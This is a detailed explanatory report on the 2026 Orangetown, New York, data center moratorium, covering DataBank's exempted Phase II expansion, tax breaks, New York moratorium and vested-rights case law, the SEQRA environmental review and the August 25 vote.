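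The starting point of the measurement could matter more. A distance measured from the building's wall would be misleading if the fuel tanks or generators stood in a yard closer to the lake. A surveyor could settle this by marking the tanks, the generators, the high-water line and the nearest house on one drawing. Sampling the lake near the site before construction would also help, because without a baseline the town would struggle to prove later that DataBank had polluted it.

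### Taxes and jobs

News 12 reported that Martynek, DataBank's chief executive, said data centers bring in major tax revenue, but it quoted no dollar figure. The Rockland County Business Journal's *Data Centers* reported that Phase I would bring new property taxes and about a dozen jobs, but it gave no tax amount. The claim may well be true. The town could check it by publishing the taxes paid on 2000 Corporate Drive before Phase I and those paid now.

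Opponents have been just as vague. Food & Water Watch's July statement listed "misuse of public funds" among their concerns without naming any funds. The group probably meant tax breaks from the Rockland County Industrial Development Agency, which can exempt companies from some taxes in return for investment and jobs. *This Data Center Is Getting a $77 Million Tax Break* (Kinniburgh, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, the AI company that rents space in Phase I, has a deal with the agency, but does not give the deal's value. Local reports don't mention a tax break for Phase II.

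More is known about Orangetown's other data centers. The Bloomberg figures below come from GlobeSt. Most of the JPMorgan figures come from *NY Taxpayers Spend $77M for One JP Morgan Data Center Job* (2026), an analysis by Reinvent Albany, which campaigns against such subsidies.

| Project | Tax relief | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, approved 2013 | Up to $43.2 million in sales and mortgage taxes, plus 12 years of reduced property tax | Not reported |
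| JPMorgan's first center, 2017 to 2024 | $36.7 million | 25 |
| JPMorgan's expansion, approved 2024 | Up to $76.7 million in sales tax | 1 |

Nearly all of this is sales tax. Data centers buy large amounts of equipment, and Rockland's sales tax rate is 8.375 percent. The exemption on the $916 million that JPMorgan plans to spend on its expansion comes to $76.7 million. Property tax relief on the bank's first center was only about $1.5 million over eight years. A data center can therefore pay substantial property taxes, as Martynek says, while its sales tax exemption costs the public far more.

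JPMorgan pays about $600,000 a year to the town and the Pearl River school district in place of ordinary property taxes. At that rate, those payments would take 128 years to match the sales tax exemption on the expansion. About half of the lost sales tax would have gone to the state rather than to local governments, but the local half alone equals more than 60 years of payments.

Steven Porath, the agency's director, told Kinniburgh that cost per job is an "outdated" way to judge these deals. He cited an analysis that found more than $100 million in local economic benefits from the expansion. He also expected over 1,400 temporary construction jobs and regular work for electricians as the bank upgraded its equipment. He added that JPMorgan's site used to be full of asbestos and produced no tax revenue. These are real benefits, and the first center ended up with 25 workers rather than the promised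 five.

Whether the exemption was worthwhile depends on whether JPMorgan would have expanded in Orangetown without it. If the bank would have gone elsewhere, the county gave up sales tax it was never going to collect. Otherwise, the exemption was mostly a gift. That seems more likely, since the bank already had a data center on the site and Kinniburgh reported that it gave only vague reasons for needing the money. The agency also has a financial interest in these deals because it earns a commission on each one. Reinvent Albany calculated that this one would bring it at least $2.3 million, more than two years of its operating budget.

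"Misuse" is still too strong a word for what is known. The agency held a public hearing on the expansion in February 2024, and nobody came. Porath says the county is following the rules as written, and Kinniburgh's report does not suggest that it broke them. Opponents would have a stronger case if they called the JPMorgan deal a waste of money. They would also need to show that DataBank wants a similar deal, because JPMorgan's tax break is not a reason to reject another company's building.

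Phase II will probably create few permanent jobs, since it is half the size of a building for which about a dozen were promised. Before anyone counts its taxes as a benefit, DataBank should say what property tax it expects to pay and whether it or its tenants will seek exemptions. The agency should then publish the value of CoreWeave's deal so that residents can compare the two amounts.

Bloomberg's data center opened in 2014 with a 12-year property tax agreement. If the 12 years began at about that time, the reduced rates should be ending now, and the next few tax bills would show what a large data center pays Orangetown without a discount.

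## Deciding whether the moratorium should cover the DataBank expansion

Kenny gave a legal reason for leaving out Phase II. "Legally we're not allowed to interfere," she said of the Planning Board on June 9, according to Traster. Traster's report mentions no statute or court decision that supports her. Rosen answered that passing zoning law was the Town Board's duty, not interference. Chris Kielbiowski called the exemption a "carve-out" that protected the developer and not the community.

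Kenny and Rosen were partly talking about different things. If Kenny meant that the Town Board could not tell the Planning Board how to vote on DataBank's site plan, she had a point. But the residents were asking for a law on data centers in general, and New York gives town boards much more freedom to pass one than she suggested.

### Whether a town can stop a pending application

New York's zoning statutes never use the word "moratorium". According to *Land Use Moratoria* (2010), a New York Department of State guide for local officials, courts treat a land use moratorium as temporary zoning, so a town's power to adopt one comes from its power to zone. The state grants that power in the Town Law and the Statute of Local Governments. In *North Bay Associates v Hope* (1986), the New York Appellate Division confirmed that town boards can also zone by passing ordinary local laws. These sources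 all support Rosen's position.

The guide also says a moratorium can halt "the review of projects currently before boards." The Town of York, in western New York, did this in July. Its *Local Law Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) puts on hold any application that has not received all its final approvals. The same wording in Orangetown would have stopped Phase II.

The most similar court case comes from the town of Kent in Putnam County. A landowner had applied to divide 137 acres into house lots, and the planning board had discussed the application at several meetings. The town board then passed an eight-month moratorium that covered the application, and the planning board stopped its review. The owner sued, and a trial judge ordered the town to exempt the application and approve it.

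In *Matter of Laurel Realty, LLC v Planning Bd. of Town of Kent* (2007), the New York Appellate Division overturned that order. It upheld the moratorium as a reasonable pause while the town updated its master plan and zoning, even though the planning board had earlier signed a court-approved agreement to hear the application. Kenny had said Orangetown's town board could not do what Kent's had done. The court's Second Department, which decided the case, also covers Rockland County, so trial judges there would normally have to follow the ruling.

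The more serious legal risk is in the moratorium's wording. Stony Point, another Rockland County town, once suspended its planning board's work on subdivisions for six months. State law gave planning boards 45 days to act on a final subdivision plan, and a developer who had waited longer claimed automatic approval. In *Turnpike Woods, Inc. v. Town of Stony Point* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, agreed with the developer because Stony Point's moratorium did not identify the state rule it was overriding. The town had to certify the subdivision as approved.

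To avoid a similar argument, Orangetown could have stated in its law that the moratorium overrides Section 274-a of the Town Law, which covers site plans. Another town's moratorium, published on eCode360, an online library of local codes, includes such a statement and bars the planning board from acting on certain site plans.

### Whether covering Phase II would have been reasonable

A court can still strike down an unreasonable moratorium. The Department of State's guide lists five tests drawn from past cases, and a six-month moratorium that covered Phase II would probably have passed most of them.

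| Test | How a moratorium covering Phase II would fare |
|---|---|
| Reasonable length | Good, since courts have upheld pauses of six months and of a year |
| Valid public purpose | Good, if the board acted for planning reasons |
| Burden shared by the public at large | Less certain, since few owners want to build data centers |
| Correct procedure | Within the board's control, including notice, a hearing and referral to the county |
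| Fixed end date | Good |

A town also has to use the time a moratorium gives it. In the Dutchess County town of Stanford, a court struck down a moratorium that had lasted more than five years, even though the town had by then adopted a master plan and drafted new zoning. Orangetown had at least hired AKRF to draft new zoning before any pause began.

The board's motives would have mattered too. Tarrytown, across the Hudson River, lost a case over its moratorium on cell phone towers because the court found that public opposition and unproven health fears had motivated it. The New York Department of State's *Land Use Moratoria* (2024), a set of training slides, says that a town may not slow development in the hope that the developer will go away. Many of the residents who asked for a moratorium on Phase II wanted it stopped for good, so the board could not safely have given their opposition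 as its reason.

The town had a better reason to cover the expansion, which was that DataBank could otherwise build under rules the town itself considered incomplete. New rules are of limited use if the next building escapes them, and the guide quotes a 1932 federal decision that compared this to "locking the stable after the horse is stolen". The court was describing owners who rush to build before new zoning takes effect, which DataBank was not doing, since it had applied long before June.

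The outcome of the burden-sharing test is harder to predict. South Nyack, then a village within Orangetown, banned new apartments because its sewers were inadequate. The Court of Appeals struck down the ban, objecting that the village had made one landowner bear the burden of a community-wide problem. One judge suggested that a temporary halt to all building permits would have been easier to defend. By the same logic, a pause on every data center would have been easier for Orangetown to defend than one aimed at DataBank alone.

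The board could have reduced the risk further with a hardship clause, which would have given DataBank a chance to show what six months of delay would cost. The guide recommends giving owners a way to apply for relief, and one court held that the developer of an adult community should receive such relief.

DataBank would have had a weak claim that the delay was a taking of its property. In a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court ruled that a temporary ban on building is not automatically a taking, and told courts to consider the property as a whole. DataBank could have kept running Phase I on the same land during the delay.

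### What DataBank gained by applying first

New York generally applies the rules in force when the board decides, rather than those in force when the company applied, as the Appellate Division explained in *Matter of Elam Sand & Gravel Corp. v Town of West Bloomfield* (2016). In *Matter of Denton v Town of Brookhaven*, a New York court applied the same principle and ruled against a self-storage company that wanted a site plan approved.

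Courts make an exception, called "special facts", when the owner was fully entitled to the permit under the old rules and the town delayed in bad faith or abused its procedures. According to Justia's *Rocky Point Drive-In, L.P. v Town of Brookhaven* (2013), Brookhaven rezoned another developer's land while a site plan was pending, but the exception did not apply because the developer could not show that it had been entitled to approval under the earlier zoning.

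The *Elam* case is a warning about the second point. A company applied in September 2010 to run a sand and gravel mine, and West Bloomfield imposed a moratorium on mining nine months later. The planning board held a hearing in April 2012 but never decided. A year later the town banned mining on the land, and the board returned the application. The appeal judges let the company try to prove that the town had acted in bad faith, but they did not rule that it had.

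DataBank would probably struggle to use this exception. Its entitlement is in doubt because the LIO zone's rules do not mention data centers. It would also have trouble blaming the town for the delay so far, since it canceled the May 27 hearing and was still revising its filing in late June. Its case would improve if the town repeatedly extended a moratorium and then banned the building.

A company that has started building may have stronger protection, known as a vested right, which lets it finish a project under the old rules. The owner normally needs a valid permit and must have relied on it to do substantial work and spend substantial money. Stopping must also cause a loss serious enough to make the work nearly worthless.

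Spending alone does not create a vested right. During a moratorium in Ellenburg, in northern New York, a company spent more than $850,000 on a planned waste incinerator, including the incinerator itself. A court found no vested right because the company had done no substantial construction on the land and had not shown that it couldn't recover its money.

Even a conditional approval may not protect a project from a later zoning change. In *Matter of Exeter Bldg. Corp. v Town of Newburgh* (2016), a developer had conditional approval of its final site plan and permits to demolish a house and clear land. The New York Court of Appeals held that the developer could not reasonably have relied on the approval because the planning board had repeatedly warned it that rezoning was coming. The court did not decide whether a conditional approval could ever create a vested right.

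Phase II had no site plan approval or building permit, so money that DataBank spent on drawings and studies would not have given it a vested right. The company could argue that it built Phase I with a second building in mind, but it would still lack a permit for that building. Rosen may have feared this kind of argument in 2022, when he asked the Planning Board to keep any second phase out of its review. If so, his fear was probably exaggerated, because a reference to future plans falls far short of a permit.

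### Town of Orangetown v. Magee

The test the court applied in Newburgh comes from a case Orangetown lost. In 1980 the town's building inspector issued a permit to Bradley Industrial Park, a company owned by John and Patrick Magee, for a 184,000-square-foot industrial building. The company cleared the site and spent more than $4 million on the project. Organized opposition grew, and in July 1985 the town supervisor directed the inspector to revoke the permit. The town later changed its zoning to keep commercial buildings off the land.

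The trial court found that the town had revoked the permit "solely to satisfy political concerns". In *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld an order restoring the permit and an award of $5,137,126 in damages under a federal civil rights law.

In 2026, as in the Magees' case, a crowd wanted the town to stop an industrial building. But the Magees had a valid permit and had started building, while DataBank had only an application. The town had also acted against a single owner in 1985, whereas a moratorium would have applied to data centers generally and required a public hearing. A court could still strike down a moratorium adopted for bad reasons, as happened with Tarrytown's. But DataBank had no vested right, so its claim for damages would have been much weaker than the Magees'.

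No local report shows Kenny or another board member citing the case, so nothing suggests it influenced the exemption. If anything, the case is a reason to settle the rules early, because once DataBank has a valid permit and has done enough work under it, new zoning will probably come too late to stop the building.

### What the law left to the board

New York law did not require the Town Board to exempt the DataBank expansion. The board chose to do so, and some of the arguments for that choice are reasonable, although Kenny presented the exemption as legally necessary.

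One consideration is the cost of a lawsuit, because a town has to pay its lawyers even if it wins. Data center developers recently sued two New Jersey townships over local bans within a month, and one suit seeks more than $300 million, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. New Jersey has its own land use law and a ban is more drastic than a six-month pause, so these cases are weak evidence of whether Orangetown would have lost.

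Another reason to exempt the expansion is fairness to a company that has already spent time and money on an application. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide data center moratorium in April 2026 and said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project already under way at a former mill, the Rockefeller Institute reported. New York towns often make similar exemptions. The state's training slides give the examples of approved construction that has begun and subdivisions with preliminary approval. Phase II had reached neither stage, so Orangetown's exemption went further than those examples.

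The best argument for exempting DataBank arose only on July 8, when the Planning Board ordered a full environmental study of Phase II. Gillis reported that the review could take six months to a year, so a six-month moratorium might have run out before the board was ready to vote. In that case, including DataBank would have gained residents little time. But Kenny had announced the exemption a month before anyone knew there would be a study.

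The board could also have compromised by letting DataBank's environmental study go ahead and prohibiting only the final approval until the new zoning was ready. The Department of State advises towns to specify whether project reviews may continue during a moratorium. The company would have lost little if the study took as long as expected, and residents would have had some assurance that the new rules would come first.

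Kielbiowski was right to call the exemption a carve-out. Food & Water Watch's *Orangetown Passes Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026) used much the same term after the August vote, and said the board had ignored dozens of comments and hundreds of letters. The exemption also gave DataBank an advantage, because it could move forward while its competitors could not apply.

His claim that it protected the developer is only partly right, because the exemption covers the moratorium but not the zoning that follows. If the Town Board adopts new rules for the LIO zone before the Planning Board decides on Phase II, those rules should normally apply to it, and they could affect DataBank far more than a six-month pause. The Town Board could again exempt pending applications, so residents have reason to read that part of the zoning amendments closely.

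### Whether the LIO zone allows data centers at all

Rosen also questions whether DataBank may legally build a data center on its land at all. The LIO zone's rules do not name data centers, so the town relies on a determination the building inspector made around 2009, which Rosen says nobody has produced in writing.

DataBank's lawyer, Lino Sciaretta, has repeatedly replied that several data centers already operate in the zone, according to Traster. This is good evidence of how the town has read its code for years. Many people would also find it unfair if the town allowed Bloomberg's building and then told DataBank that the same use had been illegal all along.

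But past practice does not prove that the reading was correct. New York's highest court ruled against an owner who had put up an advertising sign under an invalid permit, as reported in New York Appellate Digest's *Property Development Based Upon an Invalid Permit...* (2016). The owner had to apply for a variance, which is permission to depart from the zoning rules. The Town of Orangetown's zoning code is equally strict and voids any permit that violates it.

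The town's rules for the psychiatric center's grounds give Rosen some support. When the Town Board wanted data centers there in 2017, it listed them by name. The comparison is inconclusive because the board was writing a new table for that district, while the LIO rules may date from before anyone thought about data centers. The idea of making data centers a conditional use in the LIO zone is also ambiguous. Officials may have seen a gap in the code, or they may have wanted more control over a use they already considered legal.

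The inspector may have decided that a data center was similar enough to the offices and warehouses the zone does allow. Without the document, no one can check that reasoning or tell whether the determination covered the whole zone or only Bloomberg's property. If it covered only Bloomberg's, it would give DataBank little support. The town should publish the determination or admit that it cannot find one.

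If it cannot, the present inspector could issue a new determination with written reasons. Opponents could challenge that determination before the town's Zoning Board of Appeals and then in court. In Lansing, in the Finger Lakes region, two groups opposed to a large data center have already asked a court to overturn the local zoning board's decision. FLX Strong's *Verified Petition* (2026) alleges "fundamental errors of law."

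Orangetown has a practical reason to avoid such a case. A ruling that the LIO zone never allowed data centers would raise questions about the ones already operating there. It would also make a moratorium largely unnecessary there, since the town could refuse new applications.

Residents also have a reason for caution. If Rosen is right, DataBank needs a variance or a zoning change before it can build Phase II. AKRF's zoning changes could allow the project if they add data centers to the LIO zone's permitted uses.

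## The Planning Board's environmental review of the expansion

On July 8, 2026, four weeks after the Town Board commissioned the moratorium, the Planning Board voted unanimously to require a full environmental study of Phase II. It cannot approve DataBank's site plan until that study is complete. Because the moratorium excluded the expansion, the July vote has probably delayed the project more than anything the Town Board did.

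### From application to determination

A SEQRA review begins with the choice of a lead agency, which runs the review on behalf of every agency whose approval the project needs. The Planning Board is the lead agency for Phase II. The Zoning Board of Appeals must also decide whether to grant DataBank exceptions to the parking and loading rules. The company's drawings, in the Town of Orangetown's *DataBank Orangeburg Phase 2* (2025), show 69 parking spaces for both buildings. The zoning code's formula for warehouses and offices, which usually have far more staff than data centers, would require 1,009.

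The applicant fills in Part 1 of a standard assessment form, describing the site, the project and the approvals it needs. The lead agency then answers the 18 questions about possible effects in Part 2. According to the instructions on a copy posted by the Town of New Lebanon (2026), the reviewer does not need to be an expert. If the project exceeds a numeric threshold in a question, the reviewer should record that a "moderate to large impact may occur". In Part 3, according to the Town of Newburgh's guide to one of its own cases, the agency examines those effects and chooses between a negative and a positive declaration.

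State rules don't guarantee the public a hearing before this determination. In Orangetown, people can speak about it at the Planning Board's hearings on the site plan. In its legal notice for a February 2026 hearing, the board invited anyone who wished to comment, for or against, and didn't require them to live in the town. Applicants must post signs about the hearing at every corner of the property and every 100 feet along the street, according to the Town of Orangetown.

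Many projects pass through this review quickly. The Orangetown Planning Board's *Meeting of June 28, 2017* (2017) records that the board named itself lead agency for a small site plan and immediately issued a negative declaration. In 2018, the board reaffirmed an earlier negative declaration for the Bloomberg property when the owner dropped a second phase, according to the Orangetown Planning Board's *155 Corporate Drive Site Plan* (2018).

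Phase II was less likely to receive a negative declaration. State regulations presume that certain large projects, called Type I actions, are likely to do significant harm. These include any project that physically alters 10 acres or more, and DataBank's drawings show 12.67 acres of disturbance. The board could still have issued a negative declaration, but it would have needed good evidence.

### The July 8 meeting

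Residents filled all 112 seats, and more than 40 people stood outside while the fire marshal guarded the doors. Some of those outside connected a bullhorn to a phone and chanted "Vote Them Out" at the windows. Thomas Warren, the Planning Board's chairman, apologized to the room for the noise. Melissa Hoffmann of Food & Water Watch accused the board of avoiding public pressure, but she also told Traster that the previous meeting had been in a smaller room.

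A police officer said the room could hold 295 people without chairs. New York's Open Meetings Law requires public bodies to make reasonable efforts to meet in a place that fits everyone who wants to attend. Given the crowds in March and July, the town will probably need a school auditorium or a similar space for the remaining hearings.

DataBank had been before the board for more than a year and wanted a negative declaration and preliminary site plan approval that night. Its team argued that the design was smaller, that the substation already existed and that the project needed no state wetland permits. It also promised landscaped banks of earth, native plants and lights that would switch off when not in use. Sciaretta, the company's lawyer, said, "This is not a popularity contest," and told the board that its job was to look at the facts.

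AKRF's planner then told the board that, besides the firm's concerns about energy use, air quality and noise, there might be unresolved issues with climate change and with eagles nesting near the site. Another issue was how close the project is to "disadvantaged communities", the state's term for neighborhoods heavily burdened by pollution and social hardship. Since the end of 2024, state law has specifically required agencies to consider whether a project would add to that burden.

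The board voted unanimously for a positive declaration, and Traster heard a "stunned gasp" in the room. The board had already been reviewing the project for over a year, and DataBank was trying to avoid a longer and more public stage of the process. The headline of Guerra (2026), *Orangetown Planning Board denies DataBank’s request to avoid environmental review*, gives the impression that there had been no earlier review.

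### Whether the board made the right decision

Sciaretta was right that the size of the crowd should not decide the matter. But DataBank's facts mostly showed that the new design was smaller than the old one. SEQRA requires comparing a project with the site as it is now, so a building half the size of the first proposal could still do significant harm. The lack of a permit requirement is also weak evidence against such harm, since a data center can disturb its neighbors with noise that no state permit covers.

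DataBank's statement that the project would not affect wetlands is also in some doubt. In August, WAMC reported that the project would remove 2 acres of forest and 0.1 acres of wetlands, an area slightly smaller than a basketball court, on land within the range of several protected species. Removing the wetlands would still be an effect on them, though the company may be right that it needs no state permit to do so.

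Matt Heinlen, the Old Tappan homeowner whose land adjoins the site, told WAMC that the project would sit on top of "class one and class two wetlands", the two most valuable of the state's four classes. If he is right, DataBank would normally need a permit. Its drawings mark a 100-foot setback from wetlands, which suggests the designers tried to keep the building clear of them. A new survey of the wetland boundary, checked by the state, would settle whether the project would sit on wetlands.

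The board had two other options on July 8. It could have postponed the decision and asked DataBank for more information, but it had already spent a year going back and forth with the company. It could also have issued the negative declaration, but opponents would probably have sued, and the town would have had to explain why it found no significant harm when its own consultant still had concerns about energy, air and noise.

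The positive declaration carried much less legal risk. In *Ranco Sand and Stone Corp. v. Vecchio*, a 2016 case from Long Island, New York's highest court ruled that a landowner could not yet challenge a positive declaration in court, even though preparing an EIS would take time and money. DataBank probably could not challenge its declaration yet either. The board only had to find that the project *may* do significant harm, and the evidence it had supported that finding.

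### From scoping to the site plan vote

The positive declaration began a series of further steps, most of which give the public a formal opportunity to comment.

| Step | Who does the work | Where the public can speak |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | DataBank drafts a list of topics to study, and the Planning Board issues the final list | At a meeting or in writing, while the list is a draft |
| Draft EIS | DataBank writes it, and the board checks that it is complete | No formal opportunity until the board accepts the draft |
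| Public comment | The board collects comments for at least 30 days | In writing, and at a hearing if the board holds one |
| Final EIS | The board takes responsibility for answering the comments | No required hearing, but at least 10 days to read it before the board acts |
| Findings | The board states its conclusions about the harm and the remedies | No required hearing |
| Site plan decision | The board approves, refuses or attaches conditions | At the site plan hearing |

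Scoping is the best opportunity for residents to influence the study. Once the board has issued the final list of topics, anyone who wants to add one has to explain why it matters and why nobody raised it earlier. Even then, DataBank can leave the topic out of the draft, although the board would still treat the request as a comment on the draft. Specific requests work better than general objections. For example, residents could ask for noise readings from Phase I's generators or an estimate of the combined exhaust from all nearby data centers.

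They could also ask about parking. DataBank's drawings reserve land for the 940 spaces it does not want to build, in case they are needed later. The spaces would cover about 3.5 acres, not counting driving lanes. The study should state whether the 57.5 percent of the site that DataBank promises to leave undeveloped includes this reserved land.

The main safeguard against a one-sided draft EIS is the completeness check, when the board can send a weak draft back. AKRF has done this work for other towns, and its *Brewster Yards DEIS Completeness Comments* (2022) went to the planning board in Southeast, in Putnam County, 15 days after a developer submitted its draft. A complete draft contains enough information for the public to judge it, but its conclusions may still be wrong. Residents who can afford it often hire their own engineer for the comment period.

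The draft must also compare the project with reasonable alternatives, including not building it. For Phase II, these could include a smaller building, cleaner generators or a layout that puts the fuel tanks farther from the lake.

The board could still approve the project after a full study, although Rosen said after the vote that he was confident it would refuse. SEQRA lets a board approve a harmful project if it finds that the applicant has reduced the harm as far as practicable, taking social and economic benefits into account. A thorough study could help DataBank by making an approval harder for opponents to overturn. The Zoning Board of Appeals must also wait for the final EIS and make its own findings before it can vote on the parking and loading exceptions. It holds a separate public hearing.

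### The county's objection and the five votes

On July 8 Rosen reminded the Planning Board that the county's planners had turned the project down and that approval would take a supermajority. Section 239-m of New York's General Municipal Law sets that threshold at a majority plus one of the board's full membership.

For Orangetown that means five votes, one more than the four needed for a majority of the board's seven regular members. The town's website lists those seven with terms ending in successive years from 2025 to 2031. It also lists an alternate and a member of the county planning board, but neither adds a regular seat, because state law limits a town planning board to five or seven members. Approval takes five votes even if some members are absent, so any three members could block it by voting no, abstaining or not attending.

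The county has 30 days to comment after it receives an application, according to a decision posted by the New York Courts. The town's website dates its copy of the Phase II plans March 11, 2026, and the county's letter followed on March 20, so the county probably met the deadline. Even a late letter would count if it arrived at least two days before the final vote.

Rosen described the letter as a rejection, although its best-known demands, on-site power generation and batteries, are changes to the project. The letter may be both, since a county can disapprove a project and still list the changes it would want if the town went ahead. The five-vote rule applies either way, but the difference affects how DataBank could avoid it. If the county only wants changes, the Planning Board could make them conditions of approval and approve the project with four votes. The board would still need five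 votes if the county objects to the whole project, whatever conditions it attached, unless the county changed its mind.

The moratorium complicates the county's demand for batteries because it stops new applications for battery storage. It is unclear whether DataBank could add batteries to its pending application.

If DataBank substantially changes the plan during the environmental study, the Planning Board would have to send it back to the county, which could then drop its objection or add to it. If the board overrides the county, it must give its reasons in writing. The rule did not affect the July 8 vote, which was only about whether to require the study.

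### Whether the project is on hold "indefinitely"

The day after the vote, Food & Water Watch announced that the decision had "the practical effect of halting the project indefinitely." Rockland Times' *Data Center Delay* (2026) made the same claim a week later, but much of it repeats the group's press release word for word, so it is not independent support. In August, Gillis, who cited Kenny on the project's status, reported that the study could take six months to a year.

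"Indefinitely" is correct in a narrow sense, because no rule sets a deadline for DataBank to submit a draft EIS. The length of the delay therefore depends largely on the company. The vote did not stop the application, which DataBank can advance by preparing the study. Food & Water Watch seems to agree that the project is still active, since its statement after the August moratorium vote described Orangetown as "now confronting" the expansion.

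Six months looks too short for the review. State regulations give the board 60 days to issue the final scope after it receives DataBank's draft scope, and 45 days to check the draft EIS. The final EIS is normally due 60 days after the board accepts the draft EIS, or later if there is a hearing, and the findings are due within another 30 days. These periods add up to 195 days, or about six and a half months, not counting the time DataBank needs to research and write the draft EIS. The board could finish sooner, but boards often agree with applicants to take longer.

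A year would leave DataBank between five and six months for its part, which is possible, though other towns have moved more slowly. The planning board in Philipstown, Putnam County, issued a positive declaration for a theater project on July 21, 2022. More than seven weeks later, AKRF was still advising the board on a timetable for scoping, according to Werner's (2022) *Hudson Valley Shakespeare Festival Recommended Timeline for DEIS Scoping*. The Town of Wappinger, in Dutchess County, was still working on the scope for an energy company's project about ten months after its positive declaration (Town of Wappinger, 2023).

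The eagles could add to the delay. Bald eagles in New York lay their eggs in late winter, and most of the young leave the nest by midsummer. DataBank has missed the 2026 season, so if the board asks for a survey of active nests, the company would have to wait until early 2027.

A decision before July 2027 would therefore be fairly quick, and one in 2028 would not be surprising. A long review would give the Town Board more time to adopt its new zoning before that decision.

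### Phase II as of December 2026

Phase II still appears to be before the Planning Board, with no site plan approval and no finished environmental study. The last detailed news reports date from late August. The board had not set a date for scoping when it voted in July. No later announcement of a scoping session has been found, nor any report of a new design, a withdrawal or a lawsuit over the vote.

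WAMC's August report attributes its wetland and forest figures to a "Draft Environmental Impact Statement," which would put the review much further along than it seems. DataBank is unlikely to have finished a draft by then, because a draft normally follows scoping and News 12 had reported only three weeks earlier that the company had not submitted its study. The figures probably come from the assessment form, on which applicants list the acres of forest and wetland before and after construction.

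Local reporters may not cover a draft scope or a change to the schedule, so the lack of news since August is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Residents can check the Planning Board's agendas and the Environmental Notice Bulletin, a weekly state publication that must include a notice when a draft EIS is ready for public comment.

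## The August 25 hearing and the six-month moratorium

The Town Board held its public hearing on the moratorium on August 25, 2026, and passed the law the same night. It stops new applications for data centers and battery storage systems for six months but lets DataBank's Phase II continue. The pause should end in late February or early March 2027, which leaves the town little time to write permanent rules.

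### From the draft to the hearing

No copy of the law appears to be available online, so its terms here come from news reports and a press release, none of which describes the drafting. AKRF presumably wrote the law, since that was the first task in its contract. State law sets most of the steps that followed.

The county's review is usually the longest of these. A town normally has to send a moratorium, like any zoning change, to the county planners, who have 30 days to comment. If Rockland's planners took all 30 days, Orangetown must have sent them a draft by about July 26, almost seven weeks after it hired AKRF. The reports don't include the county's comments.

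The town also had to advertise the hearing at least five days ahead for an ordinary local law, or ten days ahead for a zoning change. The moratorium did not need an environmental review, because state rules exempt moratoria on development from SEQRA. Orangetown usually holds such hearings during regular board meetings. For example, the Town of Orangetown's *03.10.2026 RTBM Final Agenda* (2026) lists a 7:05 p.m. hearing on records fees, separate from the general comment period.

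Board members must have a local law in its final form for at least seven days before they vote, not counting Sundays. For a vote on August 25, they needed the final text by about August 17. A supervisor can waive the wait by certifying that the law is urgent, but two-thirds of the board must then vote for the law.

This rule made it hard to change the law at the hearing. If the testimony had persuaded the board to include DataBank, the board would normally have had to rewrite the law, wait another week and probably hold a second hearing. The residents' best chance to remove the exemption was therefore before mid-August, while the board could still easily change the draft. People facing a similar vote elsewhere will have a better chance of changing the law if they ask for the draft as soon as their town sets a hearing date, or earlier if it is available.

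### The rally, the vote and the reactions

Residents and activists rallied outside Town Hall before the meeting. The rally was also a stop on a statewide tour for a state data center bill, so its message was partly for the governor. Gillis reported that supporters of the moratorium worried about emissions, water use and how close future projects might be to Lake Tappan and nearby wildlife habitats. It is unclear who testified at the hearing, or whether anyone spoke against the law.

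The reports also don't give the vote count, which the minutes would show. The Town of Orangetown's *01.20.2026 RTBM Draft Agenda* (2026) lists five board members: Kenny, Paul Valentine, Jerry Bottari, Brian Donohue and Dan Sullivan. A local law needs a majority of the whole board, so at least three members must have voted for it, or four if the county had objected. The board was unanimous in June and may well have been again.

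Matt Heinlen, an Old Tappan resident who lives near DataBank, told WAMC that he was worried about his family. He said he was "not against data centers," which he called necessary infrastructure that belongs in appropriate places. He thinks this is the wrong place because it is beside a drinking-water reservoir, close to homes and, by his account, on valuable wetlands. He also objected to how much power the project would take from the grid.

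Most of Heinlen's objections concern the location, which a town can regulate through zoning, for example by setting a minimum distance between a data center and a reservoir or a house. Electricity demand is a weaker reason to reject this particular site, because the building would need about as much power anywhere else. WAMC reported that Phase II would raise the campus's total demand by 50 percent, which matches DataBank's estimates.

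Kenny told the critics that the moratorium was "not just about DataBank". She has a point if other companies are preparing applications, although WAMC's report doesn't name any. The law could be useful even if it doesn't help Heinlen, because the next proposal might be larger or closer to other people's homes.

Food & Water Watch, which wants both a general pause and an end to Phase II, criticized the exemption but called the vote "a concrete example of communities taking action". Beth Davidson, who chairs Rockland County's environmental committee, said the expansion "will certainly impact our drinking water and quality of life". "Certainly" is too strong because the environmental study isn't finished. DataBank did not immediately respond to WAMC.

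### What the law stops and when it ends

A New York local law takes effect only when the town files it with the Secretary of State, which it should do within 20 days. Filing usually follows adoption, as in the Town of Chester's *Notice of Adoption Local Law 3 of 2026* (2026), which reports that Chester adopted a law on February 25 and was still filing it. If Orangetown's six months began with the vote, they end on February 25, 2027. If they began with the filing, they could run until about March 14. The town clerk should have the law's text, which would show the exact date.

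The reported terms also leave unclear exactly which acts the law forbids. Gillis described a moratorium on "applications", but many towns go further. The *Draft Enfield Data Center Moratorium Law* (2026), from a town near Ithaca, would stop new applications, the review of applications and the issuing of construction permits.

The difference could matter at the 1547 data center, whose owners call their land "pre-approved" for a second building. If they already have site plan approval, they may need only a building permit, and a law that stops only planning applications might not block the project. The second building would be about three times the size of Phase II, and its planned substation could supply more power than DataBank's whole campus uses. The first thing to check in the law's text is whether it also covers building permits.

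It is also unclear how the law exempts DataBank. The law may cover only proposals that arrive after it takes effect, as Garvey reported in June, in which case it also exempts any other company that applied over the summer. Or it may exempt only Phase II. Food & Water Watch said the board was "explicitly carving out" Phase II, which may mean that the law names the project, but the group could have been describing the law's effect rather than its wording.

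The wording also matters if DataBank changes its plans, because a new application might fall under the moratorium even though the current one does not. The company therefore has a reason to revise its plans during the environmental review rather than withdraw them and start again.

The reports also don't mention a hardship exception. Without one, an Orangetown owner who suffers a serious loss would have to wait or go to court. The Town of Cortlandt (2026), in Westchester County, lets its Town Board grant such exceptions to a moratorium on battery storage. This gives the board an alternative to a lawsuit, but also a way to let a favored project through, so a good clause would say what an owner has to prove.

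### Why the law includes battery storage

The Town Board did not include battery storage in the work it gave AKRF in June, but the law covered it by August. The town said its purpose was to study the effects of both data centers and battery storage, but no report explains why the board put them in one law.

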